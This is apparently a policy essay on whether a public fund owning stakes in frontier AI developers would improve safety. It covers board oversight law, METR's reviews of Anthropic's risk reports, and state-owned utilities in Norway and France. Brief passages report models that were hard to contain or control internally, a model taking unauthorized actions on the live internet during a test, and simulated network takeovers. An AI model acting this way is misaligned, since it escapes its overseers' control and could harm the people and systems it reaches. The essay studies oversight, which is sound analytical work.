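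They had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker in Texas, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers had received bad test results for years, but the board had no food-safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Blue Bell pointed out that it was subject to government inspections, but Strine, who was still chief justice, held in the court's opinion that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, so the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

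Two years later the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing. Flight-control software on the 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety and that the audit committee dealt mainly with financial risk. They also alleged that managers told directors about safety when they chose to and mostly passed on good news, that employees' complaints about the plane never reached the board, and that directors treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the case to continue, but the directors settled before trial, so the allegations were never tested. Insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement, and Boeing agreed to add a director with expertise in aviation or product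 safety and to create an office that would hear employees' concerns.

OpenAI and Anthropic have safety committees, so their boards are better organized than Boeing's was. They would face more legal risk if they ignored a warning, such as a published review by METR. But a board's duty to monitor mainly covers obedience to the law. In 2009 the Delaware court that later heard the Boeing case dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor its exposure to risky mortgages, because it did not want judges to second-guess business risks. California's SB 53 may matter here because it made developers' safety frameworks legal obligations, which a board must monitor.

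Even so, a board could hear every month that a model had passed its tests, believe this in good faith, and meet its duty while the tests missed the danger. Enforcing the duty is also slow. Boeing's directors settled three years after the first crash. Sanders's Act might weaken the duty further, because it protects the fund's representatives from lawsuits for pursuing their goals, and a court might extend this protection to a director who neglected to monitor safety.

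### What expert evaluators could establish

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best evidence of how much skilled outsiders can learn. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from the company's models automating research was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) then assessed the August report's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The reviewers worked only from the private version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

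The experts' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods in use would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An owner who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the experts were.

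In November METR published a much deeper study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

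METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main index gave 1.9, and other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

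METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even after seeing it.

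Access still made a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up before it had inside access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. METR had published its review before then, though Anthropic did not credit it.

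The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has firmer evidence on a narrower question, whether a model can take over a well-defended company network. It built a simulated network with hardened defenses and no deliberately planted way in, then had OpenAI's models try to take it over. In its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, the institute reports that both models succeeded without help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

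In the test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Despite these limits, the institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI's safeguards depend on that rating, so a public body that owned no shares had checked the decision that matters most to an owner. But the test concerned what the models could do, and it could not establish whether they would try such an attack without being asked, which METR could not settle either.

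### Models that outsiders do not see

A developer's most capable model is often one that it has not released. Anthropic's August report covered an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz points out that the scores of internal models are evidence that progress had sped up, which someone who looked only at public models could dispute.

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In the companies' own tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company had already disclosed an example of this, in which agents with access to sensitive resources had run without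 monitoring or restrictions. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this among the company's process failures.

The Axios story relies on what insiders chose to tell a journalist, so it is weak evidence about how dangerous the models are. It does show that a company's staff can hold serious doubts that its shareholders learn about from the news. A board that asked only whether to approve releases would miss internal use. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to regularly send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

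### Who could inform a public fund

Sanders's commission could hire its own experts, but it would need many. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question at one company. Ten such studies a year at each of six developers would take about 36 full-time staff, as many as the EU has in the unit that evaluates models. A smaller staff could still be valuable if it questioned the developers' evidence instead of repeating their tests.

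The alternative is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic has gone furthest with this. In October 2025 it published a trial risk assessment with reviews by its own staff and METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). METR warned that its methods would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review. A year later, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can no longer veto what they publish, as it could with the October review. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

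The company decides which evaluators get access and on what terms, so their work depends on its goodwill. A fund with a majority on the board could guarantee the evaluators access for several years, let them report to directors without redactions, and stop managers from ending the contract after a bad review. A law could impose the same terms on every developer.

The fund could not be the evaluator itself. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. A public fund with half the shares would fail that test, and so would staff whose budget came from the fund's returns. METR avoids this conflict, although it depends on developers for access and free computing. It also works with the British institute and advises the EU's AI Office, so a fund that hired METR would draw on the same small group of experts as everyone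 else.

A safety case can help directors who are not experts because it breaks a conclusion into claims they can question one at a time. Anthropic's argument about misalignment in its August report has eight such claims. Three of them are that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities, that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment existed, the safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

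Suppose there is a 3% chance that a model has undetected misalignment, a 10% chance that a misaligned model is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The risk of catastrophe is then the product, 0.15%. If the next model is more capable and the 10% rises to 80%, the risk becomes 1.2%, eight times as high, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. METR thought that Anthropic's models were safe mainly because their capabilities were limited. A director with no technical training could therefore ask what would keep the risk low once the models became more capable. The weakness of a safety case is that whoever writes it chooses the claims and supplies the evidence, so someone with technical skill still has to judge whether the 3% is believable.

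Employees know things that don't appear in any report. SB 53 requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and to share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's board lacked such a channel. But a developer can finish testing and release a model within a quarter, so the fund's directors would want to hear of serious objections before each release. *Who Can Say No?* suggests keeping a record of who challenged a decision and who overruled them, which a director can check without understanding the model. But staff can only report what they have noticed, and many own shares that would lose value if the company delayed.

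The British institute comes closest to a public body with the skill to judge models itself. It has recruited from the industry, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and it can run the same test on several companies' models. It has mostly relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, so they could refuse. Its own security is also imperfect. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. A state could give such an institute a legal right to test any model, including internal ones, without buying shares. Congress could also demand the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Mowshowitz has urged it to subpoena the company.

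Owning shares would not make a public fund any better at judging models, and a small stake would give it almost no additional access. Board seats would give it the right to see what a developer's managers see and the power to make them wait for a decision. The fund could use both by blocking a model's release or wide use inside the company until the directors had read an institute's unredacted findings. It would then have to act on findings like METR's, in which experts thought the risk was probably low but could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

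## Whether state-owned companies follow safety rules better

Supporters of public control expect publicly owned companies to take more care. Governments have long owned power stations, water utilities, mines, railways and oil companies, and researchers have compared their safety records with those of private firms. None of these studies concerns AI, but they show how public owners behave when safety costs money.

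### Power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same American laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used federal records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned about 89% of these utilities.

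They then estimated how often public facilities broke the rules compared with private ones, adjusting for size, past violations, local incomes, state and year.

| Violation | Average | Extra under public ownership | Increase relative to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act | 11% of facilities a year | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Serious, often persistent breach | 5% of facilities a year | 1 percentage point | 20% |
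| Unsafe or improperly treated water | 0.15 per utility a year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Failure to test water or report results | 0.69 per utility a year | 0.18 | 29% |

The last row is the most informative about managers, because missing tests are usually the fault of the utility's staff, while unsafe water may come from a polluted river that the utility did not choose.

These gaps are modest. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In a 2008 study of water systems, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think that study's results broadly agree with their own after allowing for differences in method.

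Regulators were also more lenient with public facilities. A public power plant or hospital that broke the Clean Air Act was about 20% less likely to be fined than a private one. Public water utilities also faced slightly less formal enforcement, but that difference could be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro argue that a facility obeys a rule when obeying costs less than breaking it, and that public ownership changes both costs. A private firm can often pass the cost of new equipment on to customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise rates or taxes. A private firm that breaks the rules may lose customers and see its share price fall. Fining a public agency takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect, and the regulator can't credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town.

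Suppose a safety rule requires equipment that costs $10 million, and the fine for not having it is $40 million. A private firm that breaks the rule has a 25% chance of being fined and would also lose $3 million of business. Breaking the rule would cost it $13 million on average, so it buys the equipment. A public agency has only a 20% chance of being fined and would lose no business. Breaking the rule would cost it $8 million on average, so it doesn't buy the equipment. The political trouble of asking for the money gives its managers a further reason not to.

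Public agencies and state-owned companies also have influence in government. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to build the Tellico Dam in breach of environmental law, but Congress then exempted the dam. In 2003, Hua Wang and colleagues found that China's state-owned factories had more bargaining power over pollution charges than private ones did.

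Unlike a city water department, an AI developer half owned by a public fund would have competitors, private shareholders and the freedom to set prices, so its managers would not need politicians' permission to pay for safety tests. The problem with fines would remain. If the government fined the developer $1 billion, the fund would bear $500 million of the loss, so the government would in effect pay half the fine to itself. The fine would deter only the private owners. Congress, which would spend the fund's yearly payout, would also have a reason to exempt the developer from a costly rule, as it exempted the dam.

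Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the results, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He and Teodoro suggest remedies including subsidies for agencies that lack the means to comply, tougher enforcement, and privatization.

### Reactors and railways

From the late 1990s, about half of America's commercial nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The measures were fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that signal a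 malfunction. Safety at the sold reactors was no worse and probably better, even though they were producing more electricity.

Hausman thinks this happened because a finished reactor makes money whenever it runs. An owner selling at market prices loses a lot when a safety problem forces a long shutdown, whereas a utility that can recover its costs through regulated prices has less to lose.

Hausman's study mostly covers sales from one private owner to another, although it is sometimes read as a comparison of public and private ownership. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) describes the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. The sales therefore show what happened when private owners became more exposed to market prices. The improvement may also be smaller than she estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear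 safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems with her data and methods and found a much weaker effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

British railways are a better test because the government sold the state-owned British Rail in the 1990s. In 2007 the statistician Andrew Evans found fewer fatal train accidents after privatization than the earlier trend predicted. This makes it hard to argue that private owners ran more dangerous trains, though it does not prove that they ran safer ones.

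Hausman's main caveat matters more for AI than her result does. She expects private owners to be careful only where a strong regulator can shut down an unsafe plant, because the threat of a shutdown makes safety profitable. She also warns that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. An AI developer running out of money could similarly skip safety work, whoever owned it. She could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she used the frequency of smaller events, which probably rises and falls with that risk.

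Other evidence from the industry suggests that regulators matter. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors that went through longer reviews before receiving an operating license later had fewer reportable safety events. This is a correlation, although it remained after many statistical controls.

### Where state-owned companies do better

Some evidence favors state ownership. In *Leviathan Inc. and Corporate Environmental Engagement*, Po-Hsuan Hsu, Hao Liang and Pedro Matos compared listed companies in many countries and found that state-owned ones did more about environmental issues, especially in the energy industry. In China in the early 2000s, several times as many miners died per ton of coal in small township and village mines as in large state-owned mines.

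These results differ from Konisky and Teodoro's partly because the studies compared different things. Hsu and colleagues used ratings of companies' environmental policies and performance, which can improve without any change in how often a company breaks a rule. China's state mines were bigger and had better machinery than village mines, many of which were illegal, so ownership explains only part of the gap. The American public facilities in Konisky and Teodoro's study mostly belonged to local governments, and their regulators were also government officials.

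The results are compatible if a state owner gets the kind of safety it asks and pays for, but not necessarily staff who follow every rule. A fund-owned AI developer would be a large commercial company like those Hsu and colleagues studied, and a national government that cared about AI safety might well get more of it. But the developer's private rivals would be just as large and well equipped, so it would lack the advantages that China's state mines had over village mines.

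State-owned companies still need someone to check that they follow safety rules. In *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (2017), Ruixue Jia and Huihua Nie found that deaths rose when China's central government handed control of coal mines to the provinces. They attribute the increase to collusion between local officials and mines.

### Norway's owner and Norway's inspector

Norway's oil industry has separate bodies for ownership, policy and safety, as Norskpetroleum's *State organisation of petroleum activities* describes. The state holds 67% of Equinor, which operates about 70% of the country's oil and gas production. Equinor has only one class of shares, according to its *Our shareholders* page, so the state can outvote all other shareholders combined. The trade ministry manages the state's shares, and the company runs on a commercial basis. The energy ministry sets oil policy.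 The regulator, Havtil, writes the detailed safety rules and can issue orders, impose fines and shut down operations, according to its *About us* page.

Norway reached this arrangement in stages. From 1972 a single directorate handled both safety and oil resource management, and the government made the safety regulator a separate agency about 30 years later. The oil ministry kept the Equinor shares while ruling on cases that affected the company. The government moved the shares to the trade ministry after critics complained of a conflict of interest, according to EnergyWatch's *Norwegian state relegates Equinor ownership*. In 2023 it transferred the regulator from the labor ministry, which represents workers' interests, to the energy ministry, which is responsible for oil production. The prime minister cited national security as the reason, according to Havtil's *Annual report 2023*.

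Separation did not make the regulator strict. *The Office of the Auditor General's investigation of the PSA's follow-up* (2019) examined the work of Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, as the agency was then called, from 2013 to 2017. In four case studies, three of which involved Equinor, the auditors found that the agency's supervision had little effect on how companies managed safety. The agency had never imposed a fine and had suspended operations only once.

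Equinor had five serious incidents between 2004 and 2016 with many of the same underlying causes. The regulator repeatedly ordered the company to learn from them but did not adequately check that it had. Equinor's own investigation of the last incident, on the drilling rig Songa Endurance, found that financial concerns had taken precedence over safety. The regulator also knew about recurring gas leaks and a maintenance backlog at Equinor's Mongstad plant. In 2016 it audited the management system there but did not check the plant itself, and a serious leak occurred later that year.

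State ownership cannot fully explain the regulator's patience with Equinor, because the regulator was just as patient with the Italian company Eni. It let Eni start up the Goliat platform in January 2016, although Eni had not brought possible sources of ignition under control. It stopped production only in autumn 2017, after someone reported concerns about the electrical system. The auditors blamed a system that relied on trust, in which companies sometimes told the regulator in writing that they had fixed problems when they had not.

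The oil ministry, which still held the state's shares, was not vigilant either. The auditors later criticized it for demanding too little information about Equinor's troubled foreign operations, according to NewsInEnglish.no's *Oil ministry scolded over Equinor*. The state's two-thirds of the votes had not made Equinor careful. State inspectors continue to find faults at the company, including four breaches of the rules at its Hammerfest gas plant in September 2026, according to Offshore Engineer's *Hammerfest LNG Probe Highlights Working Environment Challenges* (2026).

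### Whether other countries can copy Norway

Development agencies have often recommended Norway's model to other oil producers. Thurber, Hults and Heller (2011) studied ten countries in *Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'* and concluded that an oil industry can succeed without separating the three functions. Separation worked where the state was capable and political competition was strong. Where the state lacked capacity, combining the functions in one body until capacity improved sometimes gave better results. Countries with lively politics but weak institutions had the hardest time, because nobody could run the whole industry and separate bodies were difficult to establish. The study measured the industry's overall performance, so it provides only indirect evidence about safety.

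*Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* (Heller and Marcel, 2012) looks more closely at countries with little administrative capacity. Separating regulation from commercial operations reduces conflicts of interest because the regulator has no commercial stake in the fields it oversees. But it requires a country to staff three bodies at once, and many attempts fail. National oil companies can often pay more than the civil service, so they attract the experts a regulator needs.

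### France's power to shut a reactor

France has a stricter regulator and an equally dominant state owner. In 2017 the state owned more than 80% of the electricity company EDF, and it now owns all of it. The nuclear regulator at the time, ASN, was independent of the ministries. Its five commissioners served fixed six-year terms, and ministers could not instruct them. ASN has since merged with its technical adviser.

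On 18 August 2017 EDF told ASN that part of a canal embankment near its Tricastin plant might fail in the most severe earthquake considered in the plant's safety case. The resulting flood could have melted the fuel in all four reactors. ASN heard EDF's arguments on 26 September and ordered a shutdown the next day (ASN, *Insufficient seismic resistance of a part of the Donzère-Mondragon canal embankment*, 2017). EDF disagreed that it needed to stop the reactors but complied (EDF, *Temporary shutdown of the four generation units*, 2017).

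The order was expensive. EDF lowered its nuclear output target for the year, and the price of electricity for the coming winter rose, according to ICIS's *Forced nuclear shutdown triggers EDF target revision, major increase in winter risk* (2017). EDF initially expected three of the reactors to stay shut until 2 November. In a month, those three would have generated about 2 billion kilowatt-hours, so the lost output was worth roughly €100 million at an illustrative price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The French state bore most of that loss as EDF's main shareholder. In early December, after EDF had repaired the embankment, ASN let it restart the reactors.

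| Role | Norwegian oil | French nuclear power | American AI under Sanders's two bills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manages the state's shares | Trade ministry | A state shareholding agency | A commission inside the Treasury |
| Sets policy | Energy ministry | The government and parliament | Congress |
| Enforces safety | Havtil, under the energy ministry | An independent authority | A new federal department |
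| Can stop dangerous work | Yes, but did so once in 2013–2017 | Yes, as at Tricastin | Yes, by refusing approval |

The shutdown shows that state ownership does not always protect a company from its regulator, even when the state loses money as a result, but a single case cannot show how often French regulators hold back.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that a company with a public owner still needs a regulator with the power to stop its work. Sanders's two bills together would create both the owner and the regulator, so his plan is closer to the Norwegian and French systems than the fund bill alone would be. The French case also suggests that regulators should prefer orders to fines when the state partly owns a company, because an order delaying a model's release would keep it from the public no matter who bore the cost.

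France's rule about evidence is harder to copy. ASN acted "in the absence of proof" that the embankment would hold, so it did not need to show that the embankment would fail. But engineers had a defined earthquake to test the embankment against and knew how to reinforce it, which took about ten weeks. Comparable tests exist for a few AI abilities, such as hacking into a simulated network, but not for misalignment, which METR could not confidently rule out even in models it thought were probably low-risk. A regulator that demanded proof of alignment would have had to stop those models too. Legislators would need to specify how much evidence is enough and accept that some safe models would be delayed.

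It would also be hard to tell whether public ownership was improving safety. Researchers can compare reactors and water utilities because thousands of facilities report the same kinds of events under the same definitions. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and the law does not consistently define which incidents they must report. If a half-public developer reported more incidents than a private one, it might be less safe or just more honest. Congress could at least create a baseline by requiring every developer to report the same events before the fund bought its first share.

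In the oil studies, separating the regulator from the state company worked in countries with capable institutions and strong political competition. The United States has both, but its government has few experts on frontier AI. If a public fund hired most of them, the regulator would depend on the owner for its knowledge. Heller and Marcel found that countries can begin by concentrating power in one body and separate it later, but that this usually works only if other institutions have become strong enough to check that body by then. They also suggest that outside experts can fill the gap while a state builds its own capacity, as METR already does in a small way. Congress would therefore do better to fund a public testing institute before it creates the fund, or at the same time, and to keep the institute's budget separate from the fund's returns.

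## Who answers when the state acts as a shareholder

Developers can challenge a regulator's decisions in court, and often other people who object to them can too. Shareholders usually decide in private and owe few people an explanation. Congress wrote most of the rules that restrain officials without government shareholders in mind.

### A rule and a phone call

Suppose the government wants every developer to spend two weeks testing a new model for deception before release. A federal agency would first need a statute that lets it require such tests. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it would then publish a proposal, take public comments, and publish a final rule with its reasons, a process that often takes more than a year. Developers could challenge the rule in federal court, where judges would examine the agency's evidence.

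People who want more safety can sue too. In 1981 the Reagan administration's highway safety agency dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

A public fund could get the same two-week test by electing directors who favored it, or an official could call the chief executive and ask for it. The call would take a few minutes and might leave no record. If a later official called to say the test no longer mattered, outsiders would not know they had anything to sue over.

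Officials intervened in company decisions after the 2008 financial crisis, when the US government owned much of the car and insurance industries. Kahan and Rock (2010), in *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*, recount that Barney Frank, a congressman from Massachusetts, called the head of General Motors about a distribution center in his state that the company planned to close, and it stayed open. They argue that owning shares makes interference politically easier because the public is less likely to notice it.

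Court papers from a lawsuit over Intel describe a blunter call in August 2025, between David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, and the chipmaker's chief financial officer, about the government's demand for 10% of the company. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Intel's notes record Shapiro warning against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary given to the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but said he could not predict the consequences. The minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, and two days later the board approved a deal. Intel's lawyers maintain that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of grants.

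Regulators also pressure companies informally. Shapiro's department owned no Intel shares when he called, but it controlled the company's grants. Trump stopped Anthropic's Fable model without a government stake in the company. An agency can avoid formal procedure as long as companies give in. If a company refuses, the agency needs a lawful order, which the company can contest. A shareholder with enough votes can instead replace the directors.

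### Which safeguards reach a government shareholder

The commission that would run Sanders's fund would be part of the Treasury, so the Administrative Procedure Act would cover it in principle. But the act does not require public notice and comment on matters of public property, and the fund's shares would be public property. The commission could therefore probably cast its votes without consulting the public.

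Courts might not review the votes either, because they leave alone decisions that Congress has committed to an agency's discretion. Five unranked goals would give a judge little basis for calling a vote unlawful. Kahan and Rock suggest that a plaintiff could challenge official conduct that broke Delaware's corporate law, but they consider the outcome uncertain. A phone call would be even harder to challenge, since courts normally review only an agency's final decisions.

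The Freedom of Information Act applies to agencies and to corporations the government controls, but it may not reach every record they legally control. After the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, the campaign group Judicial Watch asked the federal agency in charge for records of their political donations. In 2011 an appeals court let the agency refuse because, although it legally controlled the records, nobody there had read or used them. A commission that never asked a developer for its safety tests would likewise have nothing to hand over. If it had them, it could often withhold them as confidential business information. A regulator could also withhold test results, but it would have to publish its rules and the reasons for them.

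The Constitution binds the government but, with few exceptions, not private companies. The main case on companies that fall between the two is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had refused to display an artist's billboard attacking the politics of the Coors brewing family. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals, and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The artist still lost, because an appeals court later found that Amtrak's ban on political advertising in that space was constitutional.

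OpenAI and Anthropic would probably fall outside this test even if a public fund owned half of each. No special law created them, and the fund would have no permanent right to appoint a majority of either board. In 2017 an appeals court held that Fannie Mae was not part of the government, even though a federal agency had run it for nearly nine years, because that control was not permanent. The commission itself would have to obey the Constitution, so a user who believed that a half-public developer had censored her would need to prove that the commission, and not just the company, had caused the censorship. The Constitution would much more clearly bind a state laboratory created by Congress, such as the one Schneier and Sanders propose.

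Sovereign immunity is the largest obstacle for anyone seeking money. Nobody can sue the United States unless Congress has consented, and Kahan and Rock describe three main laws that give this consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for wrongful injuries, but not over officials' policy choices. The Tucker Act covers claims based on the Constitution, federal laws or contracts. The Administrative Procedure Act lets judges block official action but not award damages.

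Whether a victim can sue the government can depend on how specific an official's duties are. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine alleged that officials had licensed it without receiving the safety data the law required. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because officials have no discretion to skip a compulsory step. A law that required a licensing agency to collect certain test results before approving a model would create a similar duty. Sanders's fund bill does not require the commission to take any specific step before a release.

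### What co-owners can do

Delaware law protects minority shareholders from a controlling owner who enriches himself at their expense. In Kahan and Rock's hypothetical, Victor Black owns 60% of one company and 80% of another, and he makes the first give the second a contract on favorable terms. Each $100 he moves this way costs him $60 and earns him $80, while the first company's other shareholders lose $40. A Delaware judge would ask whether the price and the process were entirely fair, and could cancel the contract or award damages.

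Kahan and Rock then imagine the Treasury in Black's place, in a case involving a car lender and a carmaker. The Treasury could move the case to federal court, where none of the three laws clearly covers a breach of fiduciary duty. They think no rational lawyer would take the case for a share of the winnings, even if the breach were obvious. *When a Bailout Is a Taking* (Morris 2014) also concludes that the usual duties of care and loyalty seem not to apply when the United States takes control of a company. *Treasury Inc* (Verret 2009) argues that none of the main theories of corporate law works properly when the controlling shareholder has this immunity.

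Minority shareholders could sue the directors instead, since directors chosen by the government owe all shareholders the same duties as other directors. The directors might argue that a company that depends on the government is wise to stay on good terms with it. Kahan and Rock found no Delaware ruling on whether that defense works. They thought a court could still block an unfair contract even if every director had acted in good faith. But they advised Delaware's judges to "duck" such cases, using a procedural rule about parties who cannot be brought into a suit, to avoid a confrontation with the federal government.

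These protections matter most when one owner takes money from the others. If a fund delayed a model for safety, it would usually lose money in proportion to its stake, as the other owners would, so they would have a weaker claim than Black's victims.

Kahan and Rock (2011) reviewed ways to insulate companies from political interference, including dedicated trusts and separate management companies. They concluded that neither these structures nor court review held much promise. The remaining options were to invent new forms of accountability or to end government control quickly.

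### Who won the AIG case

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent the failing insurer AIG $85 billion on terms that gave the government almost 80% of the company. Starr International, a large shareholder led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government for more than $20 billion for itself and other shareholders, according to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Starr International Company v. US* (2017).

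In 2015, a judge of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Federal Reserve Act had not allowed the central bank to demand shares in AIG in return for a loan, so the government had acquired them illegally. He awarded the shareholders no damages because, without the loan, AIG would have gone bankrupt and their stock would have been worthless.

The appeals court threw out even the finding of illegality that Starr had won. It held that the claim belonged to AIG alone, so it did not consider whether the government had broken the law, according to Justia's *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2017). AIG's board had declined in 2013 to bring the claim. In March 2018, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

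The ruling would matter to the co-owners of an AI developer. If a government forces a company to issue shares, the right to sue usually belongs to the company, and the new shareholder may have the votes to choose its board.

### The Intel case

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing mainly on Intel's behalf to try to avoid the outcome in Starr's case. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that no law lets the government acquire stock in a listed company like Intel, and that the CHIPS Act provides only for help such as grants and loan guarantees. He also contends that Intel received nothing meaningful for the shares, since it had already earned the money or had a right to it. Intel's chief financial officer called the main grant agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares.

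Paisner brings one claim in his own name. The government promised to vote as Intel's board recommends, and he says that the directors used this promise to take 9.9% of the votes for themselves, diluting everyone else's.

A shareholder who sues on a company's behalf must normally ask the board to sue first, unless he can show that it could not consider the request impartially. Paisner argues that Intel's directors were afraid of Trump, who had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation two weeks before they approved the deal. Intel had rejected Paisner's first request for records, saying he had no credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). It later gave him some board minutes.

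Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware's Court of Chancery to federal court in April. The federal docket, on Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), lists the case as a review of agency action. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that federal law authorized the deal, and Intel's directors also want it dismissed. The hearing is on 10 December. The judge could end the case on procedural grounds, as the appeals court did in Starr's case, without deciding whether the stake is legal.

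Paisner would have trouble proving a loss. Intel's share price rose more than 300% in the year after the first reports of the deal (Rami and Griffin, 2026, *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns*), although demand for AI chips explains part of the increase. The law professor Ann Lipton told Rami and Griffin that if he won anyway, the decision would call into question the government's other stakes under the CHIPS Act, in companies such as IBM and GlobalFoundries.

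### What Congress has done about the deals

The Trump administration had made about 30 equity deals by July 2026, a former Pentagon official wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration’s Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*. She pointed out that Congress has clearly authorized only a handful of agencies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to buy equity. The administration relies instead on the CHIPS Act, the Defense Production Act and other laws that earlier administrations used for grants and loans. It has published few details of how the deals work.

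Intel had to publish the terms of its deal with the government because it is a listed company. An unlisted developer could keep most of such a deal secret unless Congress required disclosure.

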